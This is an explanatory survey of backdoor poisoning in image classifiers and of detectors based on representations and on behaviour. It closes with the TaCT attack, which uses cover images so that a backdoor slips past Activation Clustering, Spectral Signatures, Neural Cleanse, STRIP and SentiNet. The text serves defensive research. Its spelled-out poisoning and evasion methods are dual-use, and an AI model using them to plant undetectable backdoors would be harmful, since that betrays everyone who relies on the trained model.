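# Detecting backdoor poisoning in image classifiers from how each class's representations are distributed

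## Backdoor poisoning and the representations of a class

In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds altered examples to a model's training data. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a particular mark. Image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, are exposed to this attack because the people who train them usually collect images from many sources and cannot vouch for all of them.

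An early demonstration used road signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs in the training images of a traffic-sign detector and changed the labels to "speed limit". The resulting network got 89.3% of clean signs right, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, and it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The trick also worked outdoors. The researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, photographed it, and the network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

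Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who trains the network and hands it over. A weaker attacker, who only contributes training images, can do nearly as much damage. Defenders who examine the training data hope to catch this second kind of attacker.

### One poisoned classifier

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, used GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset with 39,209 small training images in 43 classes. A network trained on the original data classified 96.4% of test images correctly. The researchers then took 200 images from one class, pasted a small box on each, relabeled them as class 0, and added them to the training set, where they made up about 0.5% of the total. Over five repetitions, networks trained on this set averaged 96.5% accuracy on clean test images, so checking accuracy would not reveal the backdoor. When the researchers pasted the box onto test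 images from the class the 200 images came from, 99.6% were classified as class 0.

The box is the trigger. Class 0 is the target class, the label the attacker wants, and the class that supplied the 200 images is the source class. Tang and colleagues write the alteration of an image $x$ as

$$A(x) = (1-\kappa)\,x + \kappa\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger pattern and $\kappa$ is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. A mask of 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere gives a pasted square. A mask of 0.2 over the whole picture gives a faint overlay instead.

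The 99.6% is an attack success rate, the share of test images carrying the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. The rate depends on which images are counted. Across test images from all classes, rather than just the source class, the same network assigned 54.6% to class 0. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) excludes images that already belong to the target class, which is sensible because labeling those correctly is not evidence that the backdoor works. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a recent survey, gives a formula that includes the whole test set. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that had no effect could still score about 10% under that formula.

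Changing the labels, as in the GTSRB example, is the simplest way to poison a dataset, and most papers call it dirty-label poisoning. Its weakness is that a person who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues put 100 such images into a training set of 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and ranked the full set by how badly each label fitted that classifier's output. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned images, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one. That is enough to expose the attack, but about 80 poisoned images remain in the data.

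In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so no wrong labels reveal the attack. Turner and colleagues found that adding a trigger to these images is not enough. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The network can already classify a bird from its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. They therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify, either with small adversarial perturbations or by using a generative model to blend them slightly towards another class, so that the trigger became the easier cue. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need a higher share of poisoned images than attacks that change labels, and still succeed less often.

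### What each side controls

The attacker supplies part of the training data and can change anything in that part, including the labels. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the network's architecture, the training method and possibly the defence, but has no access to the trained weights or anyone else's data and does not take part in the training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, make much the same assumptions and limit the attacker's share to half of the dataset.

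The defender has the full dataset and the trained model, and can run any image through the model and read its internal values. Researchers disagree about whether the defender may also control training. Tang and colleagues assume the defender does not interfere with it. Qi and colleagues let the defender train networks in whatever way makes the poison easier to find, reasoning that an attacker who has handed over the data can no longer intervene. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the defender control the architecture and training. The difference matters in practice because a company that has bought a finished model along with its data may not be able to afford retraining.

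Many methods also need a clean reference set, a small collection of images that the defender trusts. Tang and colleagues tried sizes from 10% of the training set down to 1% and below. Qi and colleagues use 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Yang and colleagues use 30 images per class. Qi and colleagues suggest that a defender could take the photographs in person or get them from a trustworthy source. Images taken unchecked from the suspect contributors could themselves be poisoned.

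These rules exclude an attacker who edits a model's weights after training. Abbasi and colleagues point out that such tampering may leave no clear signature in the training data, so a search for poisoned images would find nothing.

### A class as a cloud of vectors

A classifier of this kind works in two stages. Many layers turn the image $x$ into a list of numbers $R(x)$, and one last layer $L$ turns that list into a score for each class, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities:

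$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(L(R(x))\big).$$

The list $R(x)$ is the image's representation. It has 512 entries in the GTSRB network, so each image becomes a point in 512-dimensional space, and the images that share a label form a cloud of points.

The last layer uses only $R(x)$ to classify an image. If it classifies a stop sign with a box on it as class 0, the sign's representation must therefore lie in the region that the layer assigns to class 0, along with the representations of genuine class 0 signs. The target class then contains representations of both stop signs with the box and genuine class 0 signs. Statistical detection depends on telling these two groups apart, and they may form visible clusters or mix within the region, depending on the attack and the network.

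To do that one needs a description of the cloud. The mean gives its centre. The covariance matrix gives its spread: the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal, and off the diagonal the extent to which pairs of coordinates rise and fall together. Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Take four images with representations (13, 9), (7, 3), (11, 5) and (9, 7). Their mean is (10, 6). Subtracting the mean, multiplying the coordinates in pairs and averaging over the four points gives

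$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each coordinate has variance 5, and their covariance is 4. Because the covariance is positive, points with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one, and the cloud of points is stretched along the rising diagonal.

Principal components are the axes of the cigar-shaped cloud of points. The first is the direction in which the points vary most, here (1, 1), with variance 9. The second is at right angles to it, along (1, −1), with variance 1. In 512 dimensions there are 512 such axes, and researchers often plot only the first two to get a two-dimensional picture.

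Now suppose two more images arrive, at (13, 9) and (13, 3). Both lie 4.24 units from the mean by ordinary distance, but (13, 9) lies along the cigar and (13, 3) lies across it. Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring each deviation against the spread in its own direction:

$$d^2(r) = (r-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\mu).$$

The squared distance is 18/9 = 2 for (13, 9) and 18/1 = 18 for (13, 3). Both 13 and 3 occur among the original four points, so checking one coordinate at a time would miss that their combination is unusual.

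Poisoned images also distort the covariance against which they are measured. If a fraction $\pi$ of a class comes from a second group with the same spread, whose centre differs from that of the clean group by a vector $\Delta$, the covariance of the whole class becomes $\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$. For example, if 10% of the class belongs to a second group centred on (13, 3), the variance along (1, −1) rises from 1 to 2.62. Some early defences looked for this effect. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes how poisoned samples tend to leave a detectable trace in the spectrum of the covariance, which is the set of variances along its principal components.

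That trace is easy to overlook. The variance along (1, 1) is still 9, so the direction of the first principal component is unchanged, and a plot along it alone would show the poisoned and clean groups with the same centre. The contaminated covariance also makes the poison look more ordinary. The squared Mahalanobis distance of (13, 3) drops from 18 to about 5.6 when it is computed with the new mean and covariance. This is one reason to estimate the spread from trusted images, which the attacker has not altered.

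The covariance is harder to estimate in 512 dimensions than in two. A covariance matrix of that size has 131,328 distinct entries, while an average GTSRB class has about 900 images. The formula for $d^2$ requires the inverse of this matrix, but a matrix estimated from only thirty clean images of a class has no inverse. Some methods avoid the full matrix, and others, such as the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn) of Tang and colleagues, estimate one covariance matrix for all classes together.

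### Models, classes and images

Detecting a backdoor can mean determining whether a model has one, which class the attacker contaminated, or which training images to discard. For each task, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good items that it flags. The items are models in the first task, classes in the second, and training images in the third.

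| Question | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model backdoored? | flagged share of backdoored models | flagged share of clean models |
| Which class is contaminated? | flagged share of contaminated classes | flagged share of clean classes |
| Which images are poisoned? | flagged share of poisoned images | flagged share of clean images |

False positive rates can differ greatly between the class level and the model level. For example, a test might wrongly flag 5% of clean classes, which is a class-level FPR of 5%. If a defender rejects any model with a flagged class and the errors are independent, the probability of rejecting a clean traffic-sign model with 43 classes is $1 - 0.95^{43}$, or about 89%.

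When a detector flags individual images, most of those it flags can be clean because poisoned images are rare. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned. A detector with an FPR of 5% flags 2,475 of the 49,500 clean images, so even if it also finds all 500 poisoned ones, five out of six flagged images are clean. Yang and colleagues found similar rates when they tested a detector called SAM-Beatrix on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, using a patch trigger like that of Gu and colleagues. They measured an image-level TPR of 96.6% and an FPR of 5.01%, which means the detector caught 483 poisoned images, missed 17 and flagged about 2,480 clean ones.

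Qi and colleagues ran eight detectors on the unpoisoned CIFAR-10 training set, where every flag is a false alarm. The detectors flagged between 0.8% and 15% of the images (400 to 7,500).

How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. A defender who inspects each one by hand has 2,975 to look through in the example, while one who deletes them all may lose little accuracy. Yang and colleagues removed the images that their own detector flagged on CIFAR-10, where its FPR averaged about 2% over twelve attacks, and retrained the network. The retrained network reached 94.61% accuracy, compared with 94.97% for a network trained on the original clean set.

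Identifying the suspect class first reduces the number of clean images that a detector wrongly flags. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so a 5% error rate confined to one class means about 250 clean images are wrongly flagged, instead of 2,475 across the whole training set. Qi and colleagues give this as the reason why many detectors look for the target class before they examine individual images. When Yang and colleagues removed the class step from their detector, its average image-level false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.96% to 47.07%, while its true positive rate hardly changed. However, a detector that mistakenly clears the contaminated class will miss every poisoned image in it.

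## Detectors that expect the trigger to stand out

Poisoned images are easiest to find when the trigger, rather than the object in the picture, almost entirely determines the network's representation of the image. Tang and colleagues call this trigger dominance and argue that several well-known early detectors depend on it.

### How far the trigger takes over

Their first evidence is the traffic-sign network from the previous section, which assigned 54.6% of boxed test images from all classes to class 0. Although all 200 attack images came from one class, the box also worked on many signs from other classes.

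Tang and colleagues then added more attack images, either from the same class or 200 from each additional class. The table shows the share of boxed test images, across all classes, that the resulting networks assigned to class 0.

| Attack images | All from one source class | 200 from each source class |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | 54.6% (1 class) |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (2 classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (3 classes) |
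| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (5 classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (10 classes) |

Using ten times as many images raised the rate by 12.5 points when they all came from one class and by 41.2 points when they were spread over ten classes. This is probably because boxed images from ten classes have little in common except the box, so the network has little else to link with class 0.

The researchers also pasted the box onto random images that belong to none of the 43 classes. Every network assigned at least 98.7% of these to class 0, including the one trained on only 200 attack images. The box is therefore sufficient when the image contains no real sign. When a real sign is present, the 54.6% figure suggests that the network still classifies by the sign almost half the time, so the box only partly overrides the sign if the attacker draws on a single class.

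A plot of the first two principal components supports the same conclusion. In a network without a backdoor, boxed images from classes 3 and 5 formed groups that were easy to separate. In the backdoored network the two groups overlapped, so the network had largely stopped distinguishing the two kinds of sign once they carried the box. Both groups remained apart from the genuine class 0 signs.

If the trigger stands out, the poisoned images in the target class should resemble each other more than they resemble the clean ones, which a defender can check in the representations. The trigger should also keep working when moved to a different image, which a defender can test by running altered images through the model and checking its predictions.

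### Finding a second group among the representations

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting every class in two and checking whether the split indicates poisoning. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs each training image through it and keeps the values from the last hidden layer. Within each class, the defender reduces these vectors to ten numbers by independent component analysis, a method for finding directions along which the data vary independently. The reduction helps because near and far points are hard to tell apart in very high dimensions. Six or fourteen components worked about as well as ten.

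The next step is k-means clustering with k = 2. The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. The defender therefore has to score the split, and Chen and colleagues tested three scores.

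One sign of poisoning is the relative size of the clusters. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the two clusters held 85% and 15% of its images, while the clean classes split more evenly, at most 70% to 30%. A defender who can set an upper limit on the fraction of a class that an attacker could have poisoned can treat any cluster below that limit as suspect.

Another measure is the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one. It approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 when they overlap. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. One class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison, so no threshold would have sorted every class correctly.

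Chen and colleagues recommend exclusionary reclassification, which is slower. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network on what remains, and has that network classify the removed images. Clean images mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they really came from. The score is

$$\frac{l}{p},$$

where $l$ is the number of removed images that get their own label and $p$ is the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poison. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 in the experiments and clean ones at least 3.54. That is a wide gap, but the defender pays for it with extra training runs.

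The main test used MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. The clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean, but a detector that flagged nothing would already score about 90%. The F1 score is more demanding because it combines the share of flagged images that are really poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged, and it was 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave an F1 score of only 15.8%, so the method's success depended mostly on using the network's representations.

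On traffic signs cut from dashboard video, the method flagged every poisoned image and no clean ones when 15% or 33% of the images were poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor in this dataset by poisoning 10% or less, so the experiment does not show whether the method works at those rates.

They also tested whether natural variety within a class would disrupt the clustering, by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The clustering still separated clean images from poisoned ones, with 99.9% accuracy, instead of splitting the class by digit. They attribute this to training, which had forced the network to distinguish a 4 from the merged class but not a 7 from an 8.

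According to Chen and colleagues, a poisoned image stands apart because the network detects features of the source class as well as the trigger, which differs slightly from trigger dominance. Their MNIST attack requires the network to detect both. Each poisoned digit was labeled one higher, so that a 3 became a 4 and an 8 became a 9, and the trigger alone could not determine the label. In their plots, the poisoned images lay close to clean images of their source classes. Activation Clustering needs the gap between poisoned and clean images to be larger than the ordinary variation within the class. Either a dominant trigger or leftover features of the source class can create such a gap.

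### Scoring images along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the images of each class instead of grouping them. For a class of $n$ images, the defender computes the average representation $\hat R$, subtracts it from every image's representation, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector $v$ of that matrix is the direction in which the class varies most, the same direction as its first principal component. Each image then gets the score

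$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Each image's score is its squared distance from the average, measured only along $v$. The defender assumes an upper limit on how many images the attacker could have planted, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, and trains a new network from scratch.

This works if the poisoned images are so far from the clean ones that the line between the two groups becomes the direction of greatest variation. Tran and colleagues give a condition under which that must happen. Let a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, less than half, be poisoned. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the centres of the clean and poisoned groups, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

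$$\lVert \mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold along $v$ separates the groups: less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images lie beyond it, and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images fall short of it.

A second group adds extra covariance to its class, and this term grows with the distance between the two centres. If that distance is large enough, the term outweighs the rest of the class's covariance and pulls $v$ towards the line between the centres. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of a group can lie more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the group's own centre along any one direction. The condition puts the centres far enough apart for a threshold to fit between them.

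The required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer, from 7.7 times $\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned to 24.5 times $\sigma$ when 1% is. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed at shorter distances.

It can also fail badly. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where 10% of the class came from a second group centred on (13, 3), the two groups had the same centre along the direction of greatest variation. The centre of the poisoned group therefore scores 0, the lowest possible score. A clean image at (13, 9) scores 18, so the defender would remove it before a poisoned image at that centre. The poisoned group would have to lie about 9.4 units from the clean centre, instead of 4.24, before (1, −1) became the direction of greatest variation. To deal with this, some later methods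 whiten the representations before computing the score, rescaling them so that ordinary variation is equal in all directions.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a residual network, a common type of image classifier. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a target class of 5,000, using a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger and varying its colour and position. In one case, mislabelled planes moved the bird class's average representation by only 6.2, against a length of 78.8, but raised the class's largest singular value by 35%. Mislabelled cars raised the cat class's largest singular value by 85%. Neither the length of the representation vectors nor their projection on a random direction separated poisoned from clean images well, and the same analysis failed on raw pixels.

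The removal step caught every poisoned image in more than half of the 36 runs that Tran and colleagues list for this network. In the worst run it missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The four runs with the most missed images (57, 24, 14 and 10) all had attack success rates below 90% before the removal. This fits the idea that the method works best when the network has learned to respond strongly to the trigger.

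The method removes many clean images. With a limit of 500 poisoned images, it discards 750 from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean. Removing them did little harm in these experiments, where accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. However, the defender cannot tell from the ranking whether a class contains any poison, and must guess how many images the attacker poisoned to decide how many to remove.

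The published Spectral Signatures algorithm uses one direction and forms no clusters, although Tang and colleagues describe it as a version of Activation Clustering that uses two principal components. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering can therefore fail on different attacks. Researchers still build on Spectral Signatures outside image classification. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code.

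### Probing the model's behaviour

A defender who has the model but not its training data cannot look for a second group among the training images, but can test whether some pattern overrides the content of any image it appears on. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues do this by reconstructing the trigger. They reason that a backdoor gives every image a shortcut to the target class. Getting a model to classify arbitrary signs as speed limits normally takes large changes to the images, but if a small square is enough, the smallest change that works can be no larger than that square.

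Neural Cleanse treats each label $y_t$ in turn as a possible target. Using the mask $\kappa$ and pattern $\delta$ from the earlier formula for pasting a trigger, it solves

$$\min_{\kappa,\,\delta}\ \sum_{x}\ \ell\big(y_t,\,F(A(x))\big)+\lambda\lVert\kappa\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is small when the network assigns the altered images to $y_t$, and $\lVert\kappa\rVert_1$, the sum of the mask's values, measures how much of the picture the pattern covers. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

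This yields one pattern size per label. The program takes the median size and then the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a label's size from that median. The anomaly index of a label is

$$\frac{\big|\,\lVert\kappa_t\rVert_1-\text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826\times\text{median absolute deviation}},$$

and a label with an unusually small pattern and an index above 2 counts as infected.

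Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In the GTSRB model, the true trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had a size of 14.7 and appeared in the same place. But in a face recogniser with 1,283 people, the method flagged 23 uninfected labels along with the infected one.

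The search for a small pattern also assumes that the attacker used one. On GTSRB, when the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the pattern found for the infected label was no smaller than those found for uninfected labels, and the index fell below the threshold.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, avoid reconstructing the trigger and test each input as it reaches the deployed model. Their program makes $N$ copies of the input and blends each with a different clean image. If the original is an ordinary photograph of a dog, blending it with a ship or a frog should leave the network unsure of the answer. If the original carries a dominant trigger, every blend still contains the trigger and the network should keep choosing the target class. STRIP measures this with entropy:

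$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ for blend $n$, and $M$ is the number of classes. The result is 0 if the network is certain about every blend, and 3.32 if it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes.

Gao and colleagues describe this as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures the uncertainty of each blend's prediction separately and then averages. A clean image would also score close to 0 if the network confidently assigned its blends to ten different classes. The method therefore relies on predictions for blends of clean images being uncertain, and they generally were. With a small trigger on CIFAR-10, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 images with the trigger was below 0.00000001.

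The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to these images' entropies and use its 1st percentile as the threshold, for an intended image-level FPR of 1%. At that setting, STRIP caught every image with a trigger on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 98.15% of those with a small square on MNIST. It also made no errors on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a cartoon cat laid over the whole image at 70% transparency, because blending does not depend on the trigger's size.

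*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the region that decided the classification and pastes it onto other images, rather than blending whole images. It finds the region with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the parts of an image that most raise a given class's score. It runs Grad-CAM for the class the network chose and for other classes that parts of the image suggest, then subtracts the other maps from the first. This removes much of the ordinary content and leaves the suspicious region.

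The detector then pastes this region onto about 100 clean images and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspect class. A high count is not enough to identify an attack, because a large harmless region can also cause errors by covering the object. As a control, the detector fills the same area with random noise. If the network stays confident when the noise is there but changes its answer when the real region is there, the region's content is responsible. The detector separates attacks from normal inputs using a boundary fitted to results from clean images.

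Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on a road-sign detector that Gu and colleagues had backdoored with a yellow flower. SentiNet reached an image-level TPR of 85.0% with an FPR of 13.1%, compared with 99.2% and 0.3% on a face recogniser whose weights an attacker had altered. They attribute the weaker result to the road-sign model's coarser heat map, which captured irrelevant parts of the picture along with the flower. SentiNet also needs the trigger to occupy a compact region, so it is not designed for a faint overlay like the cartoon cat.

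These three methods depend on the trigger's dominance more directly than the two that use representations. Their test images come from many classes, and the trigger must work on most of them. The trigger in Chen and colleagues' MNIST attack has no single target, since it turns a 3 into a 4 and an 8 into a 9, so there is no universal pattern of the kind that Neural Cleanse looks for. Activation Clustering still found nearly all of the poison. In principle, a trigger could also work on every class but place the poisoned images among the clean ones in the target class, where no clustering would find them.

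Gao and colleagues exclude from their threat model triggers that work only on certain source classes, and leave detecting them to future work. Wang and colleagues also expected such triggers to be hard to find. They proposed searching for a pattern for every pair of source and target classes rather than for every target, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. They reported success with one backdoor on MNIST. Tang and colleagues designed their attack to exploit the difficulty of detecting source-specific triggers, and it defeated Activation Clustering as well as the methods that probe behaviour.

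## Backdoors that work on one source class only

An attacker often needs the trigger to work on only one class. Tang and colleagues give the example of a crooked system administrator who wants a face recogniser to identify him as the company's chief executive. He gains nothing if the trigger also works on his coworkers, and most of the detectors in the previous section look for a trigger that works on everyone. Tang and colleagues call their method of planting a single-class backdoor a targeted contamination attack, or TaCT.

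### What cover images teach the network

As in an ordinary attack, some images from the source class carry the trigger and the target label. The attacker also adds cover images, which come from other classes and carry the same trigger but keep their correct labels.

Without cover images, every training image with a box on it has the label 0, and the network can learn that a box means class 0. This rule misclassifies the cover images, so including them in training pushes the network towards the narrower rule that a box means class 0 only on a sign from the source class. To apply the narrower rule, the network must detect both the box and the sign, so the representation has to depend on both. Gao and colleagues likewise warn in a footnote that a trigger will work on every class unless the attacker includes correctly labelled images that carry it.

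Tang and colleagues poisoned GTSRB with 2% attack images from one source class and varied the number of cover images. The percentages in the first column are shares of the training set.

| Cover images | Attack success rate on the source class | Trigger-carrying images from other classes assigned to the target | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% | 96.0% |
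| 0.4% | 98.0% | 6.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.6% | 97.0% | 4.8% | 96.6% |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% | 96.5% |

A share of 0.1% is about 40 images. Without cover images, networks trained with 1.5% and 2.5% attack images from one class assigned 59.9% and 63.2% of all boxed test images to class 0. Those figures include the source class, but it is only one of 43 classes, so about 40 cover images cut the trigger's effect on other classes by roughly four fifths. The backdoor still worked almost every time on the source class, and accuracy on clean images again did not reveal it.

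Limiting the backdoor to one source class makes the trigger useless on most images and requires the attacker to contribute images from several classes. Gao and colleagues point out that this can be difficult in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data, because other participants may hold the images from the other classes. The attack images also still have visibly wrong labels.

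### The argument against the earlier detectors

Tang and colleagues argue that the earlier detectors find a backdoor only if the trigger dominates. The trigger cannot dominate in a network trained with cover images, because the network must classify images with the same trigger differently depending on the sign. If both premises are true, the detectors miss the backdoor while it still works on the source class.

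The table supports the claim that cover images remove dominance. To support the claim that detectors need dominance, Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five networks with ordinary backdoors whose triggers worked on different shares of images across all classes. The more widely a trigger worked, the smaller the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for the target class. When the share reached 50%, the pattern's size fell below the first quartile for the other classes. Tang and colleagues count that as an outlier, which is a lenient standard because a quarter of the other classes also fall below that quartile. But the trend is clear, and a TaCT trigger that works on 5% to 12% of images from other classes is far below the range where Neural Cleanse does well.

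The argument is weaker for Activation Clustering, which needs only a gap between the poisoned and clean images, whatever causes it. Chen and colleagues' MNIST attack forced the network to combine the trigger with features of the source class, and the method still worked. Making a backdoor depend on the source class therefore does not by itself defeat clustering. Experiments are needed to determine whether enough of the gap remains under TaCT.

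### How each detector fails

Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored GTSRB networks to test Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering, the two methods that examine whole classes. Each of the 43 classes was the target in 32 networks, with four trigger patterns in eight positions. Every training set contained 800 attack images from one source class and 400 cover images from two others. STRIP and SentiNet examine single images, so the researchers tested them on 4,000 images, half of which carried a trigger. They also trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images from three classes.

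The table gives the false positive rate (FPR) of each detector when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the contaminated classes or trigger-carrying images. A detector that flagged items at random would have an FPR of 95% at that threshold.

| Detector | What it flags | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | classes | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |
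| Activation Clustering | classes | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| STRIP | images | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | images | 0.08% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |

Neural Cleanse did little better than chance on GTSRB. At its usual threshold, an anomaly index of 2, it flagged 3,185 classes across the 1,376 networks, and only 89 of them were real targets. Its precision was 2.8%, compared with 2.3% for picking classes at random. Its recall (class-level TPR) was 6.5%, and it flagged 5.4% of the clean classes.

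The search for a small pattern fails on these backdoors. The program looks for a pattern that makes the classifier assign more than 99% of a varied set of clean images to the class under test. The attacker's trigger works on images from one source class and few others, so it does not meet that requirement. The program finds some other pattern instead, which is about as large for the target class as for any clean class, so the outlier test does not flag the target class.

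The search over pairs of source and target classes that Wang and colleagues proposed avoids this problem, because the trigger still works on nearly every image within the source class. But a network with 43 classes needs 1,806 searches instead of 43, and the face recogniser with 1,283 people would need more than 1.6 million. Wang and colleagues suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the extra factor from the number of classes to its logarithm, but left the evaluation to future work. Tang and colleagues reply that this shortcut cannot work when Neural Cleanse has a recall of 6.5%, presumably because it would have to recognise a trigger while several source classes are still pooled together. Their objection does not apply to the full pairwise search, which remains an option for models with few classes.

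STRIP blends the input with other images and measures the entropy of the network's predictions. It fails here because the backdoor needs the features of the source class as well as the trigger. Blending a stop sign that carries the trigger with a different sign weakens those features. The network's predictions then become uncertain, as they would for a clean image, so their entropy no longer reveals the trigger.

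Some blends escape this problem because the second image comes from the source class and supplies the missing features. Tang and colleagues note that such blends are rarer when there are more classes, which fits STRIP's better result on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) than on GTSRB (43 classes). They then tested STRIP by blending each input only with images from the source class, although a real defender would not know which class that is. At a 95% TPR, the image-level FPR fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on GTSRB and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the remaining errors to interference between the two images, which destroys some source-class features even when both images have them.

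Gao and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested STRIP on their own conditional backdoor. Seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were source classes and "horse" was the target. The trigger worked on 98.2% of images from the source classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropy distributions of 2,000 clean images and 2,000 images with the trigger differed visibly. This case was much easier than TaCT because most randomly chosen blending images would come from a source class. But Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender would need known examples of images with the trigger to use this difference in entropy, and they do not assume that a defender has any.

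Tang and colleagues gave **SentiNet** even more help by supplying the exact trigger instead of having it search for the suspicious region, so the heat map cannot be the cause of the failure. The pasting test fails because the network mostly keeps its original prediction when the trigger is pasted onto clean images from other classes, so the number of changed predictions is as low as it is for a harmless region. STRIP's blends contain a faded copy of the source image along with the trigger, whereas SentiNet transfers only the trigger, which may be why it did as badly with ten classes as with 43.

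**Activation Clustering** fails at the clustering step. K-means still splits the target class in two, but on GTSRB the silhouette scores of target classes overlapped with those of clean classes, so no threshold separated them. Tang and colleagues used only this score and did not try exclusionary reclassification, the slower test that Chen and colleagues recommend. That test would help only if k-means had put most of the poisoned images into one cluster. If both clusters are mostly clean, a model retrained without one of them will still assign most of the removed images to the target class, and the test will judge the class clean.

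The result on CIFAR-10 was less severe, and an independent experiment on the same dataset was also mixed. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran TaCT with 150 attack images and 150 cover images. Activation Clustering removed 33.1% of the attack images on average over three runs, and the attack success rate after retraining averaged 65.2%, down from 96.5%. Averages like these would result if the method caught almost all the attack images in one run and none in the other two.

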